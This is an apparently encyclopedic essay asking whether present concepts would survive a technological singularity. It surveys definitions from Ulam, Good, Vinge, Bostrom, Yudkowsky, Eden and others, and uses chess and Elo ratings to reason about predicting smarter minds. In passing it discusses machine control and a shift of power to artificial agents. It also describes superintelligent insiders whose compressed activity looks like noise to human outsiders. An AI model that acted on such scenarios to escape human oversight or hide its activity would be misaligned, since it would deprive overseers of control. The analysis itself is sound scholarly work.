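# Would existing concepts survive a technological singularity?

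## What the singularity is said to do to our concepts

A technological singularity is a hypothetical transition after which human affairs change radically. Most writers on the subject expect superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task, to cause it. Some of them also claim that the concepts people now use to describe the world would no longer fit what comes after. On this view, a question like "how many people live there?" or "who owns this?" might have no right answer, however much anyone knew. Since the earliest texts, writers have usually mixed this claim with two others, that nobody can predict the world after the singularity and that no human could understand it.

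A concept, as used here, is what a thinker uses to sort things and draw inferences about them. A shopper who has the concept "price" can distinguish a loaf's price from its weight, and can infer that paying it leaves less money for milk. A concept applies where there is something for it to pick out and the usual inferences hold. In a monastery that shares its bread, "price" has nothing to pick out. "Person" could fail because its usual inferences conflict. Suppose a machine someday runs two exact copies of a tenant's mind. From "she signed the lease", people normally infer both that she owes the rent and that only one person owes it, but with two copies awake, those inferences no longer fit together. We could know all the facts about the copies and still be unable to use the concept to decide who owes the rent.

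### The first statements

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through an obituary of John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory and electronic computing. His friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1957), drafted it, and the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* printed it in May 1958. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about accelerating technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam's one-sentence summary of the conversation does not mention superhuman minds. Just before it, he quotes von Neumann's worry that humanity's interests may change and the present curiosities in science may cease, so the remark seems to concern what people will do and care about. A way of life can end while the vocabulary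 for describing it survives. Farming ended the way of life of many hunting peoples, but a historian can describe hunting and farming lives in the same language.

The word "singularity" does suggest something stronger. In mathematics, according to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Singularity*, it is a point where an equation goes to infinity and stops giving meaningful results. The formula 1/x, for example, gives a value for every number except zero. But it is the formula that fails, and the place itself may be ordinary. The North Pole has no definite longitude because every meridian runs through it, yet it has an exact latitude and explorers have stood there.

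The statistician Irving John Good introduced the idea of superintelligence. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine, and said all the problems of science and technology would then be left to machines. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gives the well-known version of the argument. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it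 under control.

The explosion depends on something like each improvement being as easy to find as the one before, and Good gave no reason to think it would be. He wrote only briefly about what the explosion would do to human thought. He said society would change "in an unimaginable way". He expected his own theory of how groups of brain cells work together to explain part of the first machine's behavior. But he declined to predict how the later machines, designed by ultraintelligent machines, would work, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" This leaves open whether people could follow the principles once a machine had written them down.

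Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the stronger claim in a January 1983 column in *Omni*, which his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* reproduces a passage in which he compares the transition to the center of a black hole and writes that the world will "pass far beyond our understanding". He thought it had become impossible to extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. A writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough that the world "remains intelligible". In 2001 he put it more mildly, writing that the result would be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus would no longer come from humans. He also thought the cause had to be something smarter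 than human, whereas von Neumann, as Vinge read him, expected technological progress alone to make the future unknowable.

The black hole metaphor is ambiguous because a black hole has both an event horizon and a singularity. The event horizon is the boundary past which no light gets out, so an outside observer cannot see what happens inside, but the known laws of physics still hold at the horizon. The singularity lies at the center, where, in a line by Stephen Hawking that the Long Now Foundation quotes, "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down". Vinge refers to the center of the black hole in his column, but he calls it "impenetrable", which describes a horizon better.

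Vinge's 1993 essay, which made the idea famous, exists in two versions. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium that March, Vinge called the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The edited version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), has "our old models", which leaves room for people to build new ones. People can also discard a model and keep its concepts. Astronomers rejected the model in which the planets circle the earth but kept the concept "planet", though they had to change what they counted as one.

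Vinge drew part of his evidence from writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do. He said they felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations reached it soon. The editor John W. Campbell had told the young Vinge something similar when he turned down a story about a superintelligent human, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. The SF Encyclopedia lists several ways to write about the singularity despite this difficulty. Authors tell the story through animals, people immune to the change, or, as Vinge did in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), characters who skip the event in suspended time. The difficulty is good evidence about the craft of fiction. But a novelist's inability to write a superhuman character's thoughts shows something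 about human imagination, and rather little about whether words like "city" or "war" would apply to what that character builds.

Vinge also expected the coming regime to differ from the human past as much as humans differ from the lower animals. Humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can run what-ifs in their heads, but a strongly superhuman mind would have to differ from ours in more than speed. To show this, Vinge asked his audience to imagine a dog's mind running very fast, and whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. The comparison with animals gives some support to the idea that humans would fail to understand such a mind, but less to the idea that human concepts would fail to apply. A dog doesn't know what a motorway is for, but if it has something like a category for danger, the motorway belongs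 in it.

Vinge named particular concepts that would fail, and said why, only toward the end of the essay. He expected superhuman minds to communicate at bandwidths far above speech, to copy and merge pieces of ego, and to enlarge or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem. The concept of a self assumes that minds stay separate, and the technology would make that assumption false. He thought the same was true of good and evil. This is the only real argument for conceptual failure in these early texts.

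Good thought an ultraintelligent machine more probable than not within the twentieth century, and Vinge said he would be surprised to see greater-than-human intelligence before 2005 or after 2030. Current forecasts fall within Vinge's range. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI researcher arriving in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under".

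### Three separate claims

*Unpredictability* is the claim that nobody can now predict, even probabilistically, what will happen after the singularity. *Incomprehensibility* is the claim that humans could not understand the posthuman world or its minds even if someone showed and explained them. (A posthuman is a descendant of humans or their technology that is no longer human.) *Conceptual failure* is the claim that our present concepts would have no correct or useful application in that world. Ordinary cases show that any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

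Nobody can say today whether it will rain in Lisbon on a particular afternoon next spring, but when the afternoon comes, "rain" and "wind" will describe the weather, and anyone who looks outside will understand it. Weather is a mild case, because climate records still give us odds, and the unpredictability claim rules out even those. But if the climate became so disturbed that the records were worthless, it would still either rain or not.

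Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof, from the 1990s, is more than a hundred pages long, and most people could not follow it even with a patient teacher. Yet someone who understands none of it can predict with complete confidence that no computer search will ever find a counterexample, and the concept "whole number" has not changed. This everyday case is also milder than the claim about posthumans, since some people do understand the proof, but a proof that no human could follow would justify the same prediction.

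Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. The idea is easy to understand, but it applies to nothing because no such substance exists. A burning candle instead takes oxygen from the air. Chemists who believed in phlogiston still correctly predicted that a candle under a glass jar will go out, reasoning that the trapped air would fill with phlogiston until it could hold no more.

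In practice the claims bear on one another. If the concept "person" fails, the question of how many persons will be alive in 2200 has no answer, which is a worse position for a forecaster than not knowing the answer. But even if present concepts fail, people might still be able to learn new ones, as chemists learned "oxygen". Anyone who denies this must also argue that the world after a singularity would be incomprehensible, and that claim needs its own evidence.

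### How much would fail

Conceptual failure may be total or partial. If it were total, no present concept would apply both correctly and usefully after the singularity, and "cause", "number" and "before" would fail as well as "person" and "price". The definition includes "usefully" because "something will happen" is correct of any future, and a believer in total failure can concede this without much weakening their position.

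Vinge's argument about selves supports only a partial failure of our concepts, and he seems to have seen this. In the symposium text, the singularity contradicts "some of our most deeply held notions of being", but Vinge added that much of what people value, including knowledge and memory, need never be lost. He described the new era in terms of bandwidth, cooperation and change, concepts his 1993 audience already had. If he had believed that all our concepts would fail, he could hardly have begun the essay, since "intelligence" and "faster" are present concepts too.

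A concept can also fail in some cases and hold in others. Vinge imagined unaltered humans continuing to live alongside their successors, and "person" would fit those humans as well as it does now. Anyone who claims partial failure should therefore say which concepts fail, in which cases, and which background fact would have to disappear. For example, "person" depends on minds staying separate, and "price" depends on exchange and on things being scarce enough to be worth exchanging, but "seven" does not seem to depend on any fact about intelligence.

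Rules of reasoning can survive even when our concepts are bad. Concepts make up a thought, while rules of reasoning govern the step from one thought to the next. For example, "All metals contain phlogiston; tin is a metal; so tin contains phlogiston" is a valid inference about a substance that does not exist. When Vinge wrote that the change would be "a throwing-away of all the human rules", the context suggests he meant the pace of events and the loss of control over them, rather than the loss of logic.

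Probability holds up in much the same way. The probabilities of a full list of mutually exclusive possibilities must add up to one. If a bettor in 1800 lists the ways most people might cross the Atlantic in 2000, and gives sailing ships 0.7 and balloons 0.1, he must give 0.2 to "something else". The arithmetic is sound even though he has no concept of an airliner. But he can't work out from the 0.2 how long the crossing will take or what it will cost, so a forecast can be correct but nearly uninformative when the forecaster lacks the relevant concepts.

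Induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, looks the most exposed. Bertrand Russell described a farmer who feeds a chicken every day until the day he wrings its neck. The concepts "food" and "farmer" still applied on the last morning, but the chicken's prediction failed because the pattern depended on the farmer's purposes, which the earlier feedings did not reveal. An economist who extends today's trends through a singularity could make the same mistake even if "wage" and "output" still applied. The mistake would not show that induction had stopped working, because people know from experience, and so by induction, that patterns often break when the process behind them changes.

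## How the singularity has been defined, and which definitions imply a conceptual break

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) lists nine meanings of "technological singularity", ranging from accelerating growth to the moment when growth starts to slow down. He found several of them mixed together in Vinge's 1993 essay. None of the nine defines a singularity as the failure of present concepts. The nearest are a "prediction horizon", past which the future becomes impossible to predict from what we now know, and a "phase transition" to new forms of organization, such as posthumans succeeding humanity. So anyone who expects our concepts to stop applying after a singularity must base that on either the metaphor in the word or an argument about what the new minds would do.

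### What fails at a mathematical singularity

Take a quantity *x* that starts at 1 and grows by 5% a year, compounded continuously. This is exponential growth. After 19 years *x* is about 2.6, and the formula gives a finite number for every later year, however distant. Now let the growth rate rise in step with *x*:

dx/dt = kx², which gives x = x₀/(1 − k·x₀·t)

This is hyperbolic growth. With x₀ = 1 and k = 0.05 per year, *x* again starts out growing at 5% a year, and after ten years it is only slightly ahead of exponential growth, at 2 compared with 1.6. But by year 19 it has reached 20 and is growing at 100% a year. At year 20 the formula divides by zero, so *x* has no value. At year 21 the formula gives −20, which is not a plausible forecast.

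The same process can look much less dramatic when measured by the time a computer needs for one calculation. If *x* is the computer's speed, that time is 1/*x*. It falls in a straight line from 1 at the start to 0, an ordinary number, at year 20, when the speed would become infinite. No machine can calculate in zero time, so the equation must stop describing the computer before year 20. The words "second" and "calculation" apply to the computer throughout.

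Some economic theories predict this kind of growth. In a model by Michael Kremer that Sandberg reviews, technology improves faster when there are more people to invent things and more existing technology to build on, and population rises to whatever number the technology can feed. Together, these assumptions make population grow at a rate proportional to its square, as in the equation above. More generally, if knowledge *X* grows at the rate gX^φ, growth is exponential when φ is 1 and reaches infinity at a finite date when φ is any higher, even 1.01. Some economists reject such models because infinite knowledge is impossible. Sandberg thinks this is premature, because a model can fit the present and near future well and stop applying later.

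One of these dates, mid-November 2026, has just passed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population that went to infinity at that time. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) uses their forecast as a warning against extrapolating rapid growth. Population growth slowed, and the United Nations projections the paper cites have population leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100. When the forecast date arrived, a little over eight billion people were alive and the concept of population still applied.

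The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) discussed a version for machines that goes back to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. Suppose researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and machines as capable as the researchers then take over. The first doubling takes two years. The machines now work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years

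These speeds also lie on a hyperbola, 4/(4 − t). After ten doublings, the machines are 1,024 times faster and about a day and a half of the four years remains. Chalmers did not believe the series would complete, because the laws of physics limit how fast anything can compute. He thought machines might still far exceed human level before they reached those limits. He used "singularity" for Good's process of machines designing better machines, whether or not it ends in an infinity.

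The center of a black hole is a harder case. General relativity gives an infinite density there, and most physicists conclude that the theory is incomplete and look for a quantum theory of gravity to replace it. Some also suspect that the replacement will not include the concepts "distance" and "before" at the smallest scales. If they are right, some concepts fail along with the model. But they would need evidence from physics to establish this, because the infinity alone shows only that the current equations no longer apply.

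Vinge (2005), in the conference slides *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, explained that "some regularity property is lost" at a mathematical singularity. Nothing has to become infinite there, and Vinge did not mean that anything would. A V-shaped graph, for example, has a definite height at its lowest point but no definite slope, because the line turns a corner. Vinge also had in mind the physicist's sense of a place where the rules change profoundly. Such a change could affect our concepts greatly or hardly at all. When a country switches from driving on the left to driving on the right, the rules change overnight for everyone on the road, but people still need the concepts "left", "right" and "road" to state the new rules.

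### The 1998 symposium

Much of the effort to sort definitions of the singularity began with a symposium that the economist Robin Hanson organized in 1998, because he felt that conversations about the subject ranged too widely to examine anything closely. Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, reports that he invited 34 people, including Good, to comment. Thirteen did, though Good did not, and Vinge answered each of them. From September 6 to 20, anyone could join the discussion on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for radical technology. Chislenko (1998), announcing the published discussion that November, repeated a description of the singularity as "a black hole in the Extropian worldview". *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprinted eight of the comments as a book chapter.

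The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three things that people called the singularity. "Verticality" is a point at which technology develops extremely fast. "Superintelligence" is the creation of minds smarter than human. "Unpredictability" is a point beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe in all three. Bostrom asked whether, if machines became superintelligent very fast but the results were predictable, there would have been no singularity or one that Vinge had described wrongly. He considered this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people did not talk past each other. He wanted to keep Unpredictability out of the definition. He pointed out that if it were true, nobody would have a reason to try to make the singularity go well, since nobody could predict the effects of any present action.

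None of Bostrom's three notions includes a failure of concepts. Even Unpredictability counts against a total failure, because it makes an exception for what can be deduced from physics. Anyone who deduces that no future ship will travel faster than light is applying the concepts "ship", "faster" and "light" to that future.

Anders Sandberg, who later made the list of nine, had an earlier list of three definitions, which the writer Damien Broderick passed on to the symposium. In the "Transcension", people become completely different and unknowable by augmenting themselves or by uploading (copying their minds into computers). The "Inflexion Point" is the middle of an S-shaped curve of progress, where progress stops accelerating and begins to slow. The "Prediction Horizon", or "Wall", is the date after which the world becomes too weird to predict or understand. The Inflexion Point has no bearing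 on our concepts, and the Prediction Horizon combines unpredictability with incomprehensibility but doesn't include conceptual failure. The Transcension comes closest to a conceptual break. If the new beings were *completely* different, none of our words for people would fit them. But a being made by scanning a human mind starts out with human memories and habits of thought, so Sandberg's description can only be true of some much later stage. Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous of the three ideas because people used it to end discussions, much as believers do by appealing to the will of God.

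Alexander Chislenko, the only participant to put concepts into the name, preferred "Concept Horizon" to "singularity" because a horizon belongs to an observer, can be approached from many places, and moves away as one walks toward it. He thought most people had already reached the point of incomprehension, and that more and smarter machines would leave them about as confused as before. He also expected the concept of a thing's fixed identity to become obsolete. Future systems would be temporary assemblies of small units, put together for a purpose and then dissolved. He proposed that people think of themselves as processes instead of fixed things.

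Chislenko's definition therefore includes conceptual failure, but of a kind that people can do something about. Someone who learns to think in terms of processes moves their own horizon without moving anyone else's. If he is right, the claim that "our" concepts will fail on some date is badly put, because it leaves out whose concepts they are and what those people could learn before then.

Several participants, including Hanson and Damien Sullivan, doubted that superhuman minds would be beyond human understanding, and Bostrom and Michael Nielsen thought some things about the world after a singularity could be predicted. Vinge conceded much in his reply. He considered verticality only a plausible side effect of superintelligence. He weakened his main claim to say that superhuman minds would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", though his intuition still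 favored the stronger version. He explained that the metaphor referred to a place where "a smooth simple model fails and some more complicated description is necessary". On that reading, people can still describe a singularity, but the description has to be longer. Hanson wrote to the mailing list on September 7 that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though Vinge still liked the word for some reason.

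One passage in Vinge's reply does concern concepts. He wrote that the more closely he looked at self-awareness and mortality, "the more diffuse and elusive the objects become". Most people take their self-awareness to be the most concrete thing they know, and he expected big surprises once people had tools for working on it directly. This is a reason to expect some concepts to fail, but the trouble comes from close analysis and from the tools, and Vinge had already run into it in 1998, without any superintelligence.

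### Definitions since 1998

The symposium didn't settle the usage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), complained that people were mixing up three schools of thought. He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong one. The "Accelerating Change" school holds that technology feeds on itself and speeds up, and its strong claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. The "Event Horizon" school, which he identified with Vinge, expects smarter minds to make a future "weirder by far than most science fiction". Its strong claim is that the future is "absolutely unpredictable", because a person would have to be as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. The "Intelligence Explosion" school expects smarter minds to make still smarter ones, and its strong claim is that this process escalates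 like a nuclear chain reaction until it reaches physical limits.

Yudkowsky thought the core claims supported one another but the strong claims conflicted. Extending today's curve of computing power to 2099 means trying to predict what superhuman minds will do, which the strong Event Horizon claim rules out. It also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after minds begin to run at the speed of transistors, which contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim. The strong Intelligence Explosion claim also conflicts with the strong Event Horizon claim, because it is a prediction that superhuman minds will go on improving themselves up to the limits of physics.

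None of the six claims mentions conceptual failure. Yudkowsky illustrated the Event Horizon with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. He wrote that to know where it would move, you must play at its level. But everyone at the match could describe its moves in existing chess terms. The example provides little evidence about conceptual failure either way, because the rules of chess guarantee that every move will use a bishop, a pawn or some other familiar piece.

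Transpolitica's undated chapter *What is the Singularity?* includes unpredictability in its definition, along with a radical break in history, AI that is comprehensively smarter than humans, and a transition of at most about a decade. It illustrates unpredictability with a nuclear bomb that a terrorist has wired to a radioactive trigger. Nobody can predict when the bomb will go off, though it will clearly be devastating. The chapter also cites the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote about "singular points" in 1873. One of his examples was a rock balanced on a mountainside, where an imperceptible nudge can decide what follows, although the valleys it could end up in are already known.

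Ray Kurzweil's definition does mention concepts. In a passage of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that Transpolitica quotes, he wrote that the coming epoch "will transform the concepts that we rely on to give meaning to our lives", and he gave business models and death as examples. Digital cameras destroyed the business model of selling film but left the concept of a business model intact, and analysts used it to explain what had gone wrong. The concept of death could break down if a person's body had died while a copy of their mind carried on. But Kurzweil wrote that concepts would be transformed, and a transformed concept is still in use. He also thought that growth would stay exponential and finite, so the singularity would only appear to be a break because our present way of understanding things is limited.

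After years of collecting rival accounts of the singularity, Eden concluded in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) that every careful account combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. He comes closer than anyone else cited here to making conceptual failure part of the definition. He wrote that quantities such as density become "infinite, or rather meaningless" at the center of a black hole, and that IQ would likewise become meaningless for minds orders of magnitude more intelligent than ours. He described the result as "a discontinuity in our ontological and epistemological account of our existence", meaning a discontinuity in what we say exists and how we claim to know it.

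The IQ example supports much less than this. An IQ score ranks a person against a human population, with the average at 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 200 would belong to about one person in 76 billion, so the scale stops being meaningful at levels we would still call human genius. But Eden could not define superintelligence if the concept "more intelligent" failed too. He also reports the view of the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects the discontinuity. Chaisson argues that, on a cosmic scale, the step would be no more important than earlier ones toward complexity. Thorstad's definition has the same outline as Eden's, but the break he describes is a shift of power, after which our fate depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents. The concepts of "fate" and "power" would still apply after that shift.

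In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defines a singularity as an infinite change of some observable quantity in a finite time. He distinguishes insiders, the software minds taking part, from outsiders, the ordinary humans watching. If the insiders turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, the outsiders can at first record the activity and study it in slow motion, though they fall further and further behind. Eventually they can measure only coarse properties such as heat, and Hutter doubts that they would still connect what they see with intelligence. The insiders have inventions, fashions and art, but they may not feel any acceleration if everything around them speeds up equally. Hutter therefore asks whether an explosion has actually happened if neither group experiences one.

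On this account, the concept "society" applies correctly to the lump of matter and the insiders use it every day, but the outsiders can't use it because they can't tell where it applies. This is mainly a case of incomprehensibility. Hutter supports it with a result from information theory, that perfectly compressed data look like random noise, and the insiders would have good reasons to compress theirs. But data look like noise only to someone who can't decompress them. The insiders must be able to, and early on, as Hutter allows, they might choose to slow down and explain themselves.

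| Definition | What makes it a singularity | Conceptual failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's three notions | Very fast progress; superhuman minds; an unpredictable future | Absent |
| Sandberg's Inflexion Point and Prediction Horizon | Progress starts to slow; the world gets too weird to follow | Absent |
| Sandberg's Transcension | People become something unknowable | Possible consequence |
| Chislenko's Concept Horizon | The future outruns an observer's concepts | Part of the definition, but relative to the observer |
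| Yudkowsky's three schools | Acceleration; smarter minds; runaway self-improvement | Absent |
| Kurzweil | Rapid change that transforms human life | Change of concepts is part of it, failure is not |
| Chalmers | Machines design better machines | Absent |
| Hutter | Infinite change in finite time | Possible consequence for outsiders only |
| Eden | Acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence | Partial failure is part of it |
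| Thorstad | Accelerating machine intelligence ends human control | Absent |

### The case for abandoning the word

A 2023 paper in *Philosophy & Technology* argues for giving up the concept of a technological singularity. It presents a trilemma against people who think that a singularity is likely soon and that we should act now to make it go well. The author argues that their concept has a literal sense, a metaphorical sense or no sense at all, and finds fault with each option.

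Taken literally, a singularity is a point where a formula's value becomes infinite, and such points probably never occur in nature. In a simple formula for water circling a drain, the water's speed is inversely proportional to its distance from the center, so the formula gives an infinite speed at the center, which real water never reaches. Kurzweil's chart of evolutionary milestones fits a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2029, even though he speaks of exponential growth. Andrey Korotayev, who studied such curves, interprets such dates as turning points after which change slows down.

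Taken metaphorically, "singularity" means a technological transformation of human life, and its believers usually cite the long acceleration of technology as evidence. The author replies that the same data fit a logistic curve, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off, as natural growth generally does. The evidence therefore does not favor a singularity over growth that levels off. If the concept has no sense at all, predictions that use it are meaningless and impossible to test. The author recommends dropping the concept and working on real problems.

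The objection to the literal sense is sound, but it applies to few accounts of the singularity. Sandberg found hardly anyone who thought infinite progress plausible, and neither Vinge's singularity nor Chalmers's requires it.

The objection to the metaphorical sense confuses what a word means with how much evidence there is for a claim that uses it. "Housing bubble" is a metaphor, and it is still one after the evidence for a bubble becomes plain, such as when half the buyers in a city owe more than their homes are worth. At most, the paper shows that one argument for a singularity, the argument from past acceleration, is weak. The paper adds that this argument is so popular that an equally influential replacement is hard to imagine, but Good's argument about machines that design machines is older and doesn't depend on a historical trend.

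Leveling off is also compatible with superintelligence, because knowing that a growth curve is S-shaped doesn't tell us where its ceiling is. Sandberg writes the logistic curve as X′ = r(K − X)X, where K is the ceiling. If human-level ability is 10 on some scale and the ceiling is 1,000, the percentage growth rate at human level is still 99% of what it would be near zero, and at ten times human level it is 90%. If the ceiling is 12, growth levels off at 1.2 times human level.

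Thorstad's doubts about growth are a separate matter, and better supported. He allows that machines may approach human intelligence but questions whether their intelligence would keep accelerating through several more orders of magnitude. Good ideas usually get harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling the capacity of their hardware between 1971 and 2014 only by spending vastly more, as the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. The forecasts for 2027 in the previous section are a reason to question his position, since AI that replaces the best human researchers would greatly increase the amount of research. But it would not by itself make the remaining ideas easier to find, so both sides could be partly right.

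Whether our concepts survive depends less on the growth rate than one might think. The tenant's two copies would make the concept of a person hard to apply even if they were no more intelligent than she was and the machine running them had taken a century to build. The trilemma's author concedes that superhuman machines could arrive without anything worth calling a singularity. People who followed the advice to drop the word would lose little, since everything in the table has a plainer name.

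## Whether a less intelligent mind can predict or understand a more intelligent one

People can drop the word "singularity" and keep the event-horizon argument, because it depends on the gap between two minds and not on how fast anything grows. It lies behind the strong claim of the Event Horizon school in Yudkowsky's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Spelled out, it has five steps:

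1. To know what a mind will do, you must be at least as intelligent as it is.
2. No human will be as intelligent as a superintelligence.
3. So no human can know what a superintelligence will do.
4. The world after the singularity will be whatever superintelligences make of it.
5. So no human can know what that world will be like.

Some writers treat our not knowing what the world will be like after a singularity as if it meant we couldn't understand that world, and treat that as if it meant we have no concepts that fit it.

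The usual example supporting the first step is the chess computer Deep Blue, since anyone who could always predict its next move could play as well as it did. But chess also shows what is wrong with the argument.

### What a weak chess player can predict

The Elo rating system turns the gap between two chess players into a forecast. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

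E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

Equal players each have an expected score of 0.5. The stronger player's expected score rises to 0.76 with a gap of 200 points and 0.91 with a gap of 400. With a gap of 800 points, roughly the distance between a good club player and the world champion, it is 1/(1 + 10⁻²), or 0.99. In a hundred games the club player should expect about one point, perhaps from two draws. The result becomes easier to predict as the gap widens, even though the club player can't predict the champion's moves and would probably do even worse at predicting those of someone stronger.

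Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, describes the same situation from the weak player's side. Suppose Garry Kasparov plays an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Asked to guess the next move, Yudkowsky would look for the best move he could find, and he would name the same one whether Kasparov or Mr. G was about to play. His belief that Kasparov is better changes only his forecast of the result. He also gives the example of a visitor whose friend is driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict any of the turns, but he knows where the car will end up. A reader of the post replied that this isn't strange, since a thermostat works the same way. Nobody can predict when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and the number of people in the room, but the room will stay at 20°C.

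In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Yudkowsky described "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". Arbital, a website that explained ideas from AI safety research, named this balance after Vinge. Its article *Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to show that a forecast of the result is more than a summary of forecasts about the moves. In a chess game against Deep Blue, you write down how likely you think each legal move is before the machine plays. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. In any given position, your forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

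For example, suppose that ten times in a game the machine must choose between two moves, one that keeps a winning position and one that throws it away. You can't tell which is which, so you give each move 50%. Deep Blue finds the right move every time, while RandomBlue finds all ten with probability 1/2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Your forecasts of the individual moves were equally good for both machines, but you couldn't work out where each move leads. A player who could would not have given each move 50%. So if Deep Blue makes a move you thought absurd, you should suspect that it is better than anything you had considered, whereas if RandomBlue makes one, you are probably about to win.

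So the fifth step of the argument does not follow from the third and fourth, because a person may have no idea what a superintelligence will do next and still know a good deal about the eventual outcome.

How much a forecaster can know about a more intelligent mind depends on conditions that chess supplies. Everyone knows that Deep Blue's programmers built it to win. If nobody knew its goal, we could infer from an 800-point Elo gap only that it would probably achieve some unknown goal. Bostrom argued in 1998 that people might predict the world after a singularity from the values of whoever builds the first superintelligence, but added that they might not be able to work out what those values require. For example, someone who knew that a machine would maximize pleasure might have no idea what physical arrangement does that. Rivals also make forecasting harder, because the Elo formula gives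 each of two equally rated players an expected score of 0.5, however good they both are. A forecaster who doesn't know the goal can still make some inferences. *Vingean uncertainty* describes people finding a huge alien machine with superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the power is for.

### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tries to prove that people cannot accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals. In a one-paragraph proof, he argues that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be as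 smart as the superintelligence. This is a contradiction, because a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

This establishes less than the paper's title suggests. If nobody can predict *every* decision, each of us would get at least one wrong, but many decisions could still be easy to predict. When Deep Blue is in check and has only one legal move, a beginner can name it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* therefore restricts the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play. This excludes noughts and crosses, where many children know how to force a draw and a superintelligence could not outplay them.

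The proof also assumes that anyone who can predict a decision is smart enough to have made it. A reader of the Arbital article asked whether a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by running its program with pencil and paper. In principle, a person could. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so at one position a minute, a person would need nearly 70,000 years to reproduce three minutes of its search. They would find the right move without getting any better at chess. To exclude such cases, Yampolskiy would have to require that people predict unaided and in time for the prediction to be useful. Arbital does require that they predict unaided, with the words "without machine aid".

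A mind can be unpredictable to us without being more intelligent than we are. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that an AI less competent than a human could surprise us by searching options that people find hard to handle.

Yampolskiy accepts that people may do better than chance at predicting superintelligent systems. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. In a game such as chess, this is plausible for the stronger player's moves but wrong for the result. Leaving draws aside, the result of a game between equals carries one bit of information, the same as a coin toss, while the result of a game between players 800 Elo points apart carries about 0.08 bits on average.

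Yampolskiy's best argument for a stronger kind of unpredictability, which he takes from Arbital, is historical. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth could do, although both had the same kind of brain. We have little reason to think that we are the first generation to know all the real laws of nature, so a superintelligence might win by means that we would not understand even after seeing them. That may well be right, but a tenth-century garrison that somehow knew its attackers came from a thousand years ahead could have predicted defeat without being able to imagine an air strike. We also know the rules of some fields well enough to exclude surprises. Yampolskiy's paper gives the example of turning lead into gold by ordinary chemistry, which no amount of intelligence should make possible. The essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts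 of superintelligent AGI?* goes further and suggests that any energy system a superintelligence builds will be one that humans had at least considered.

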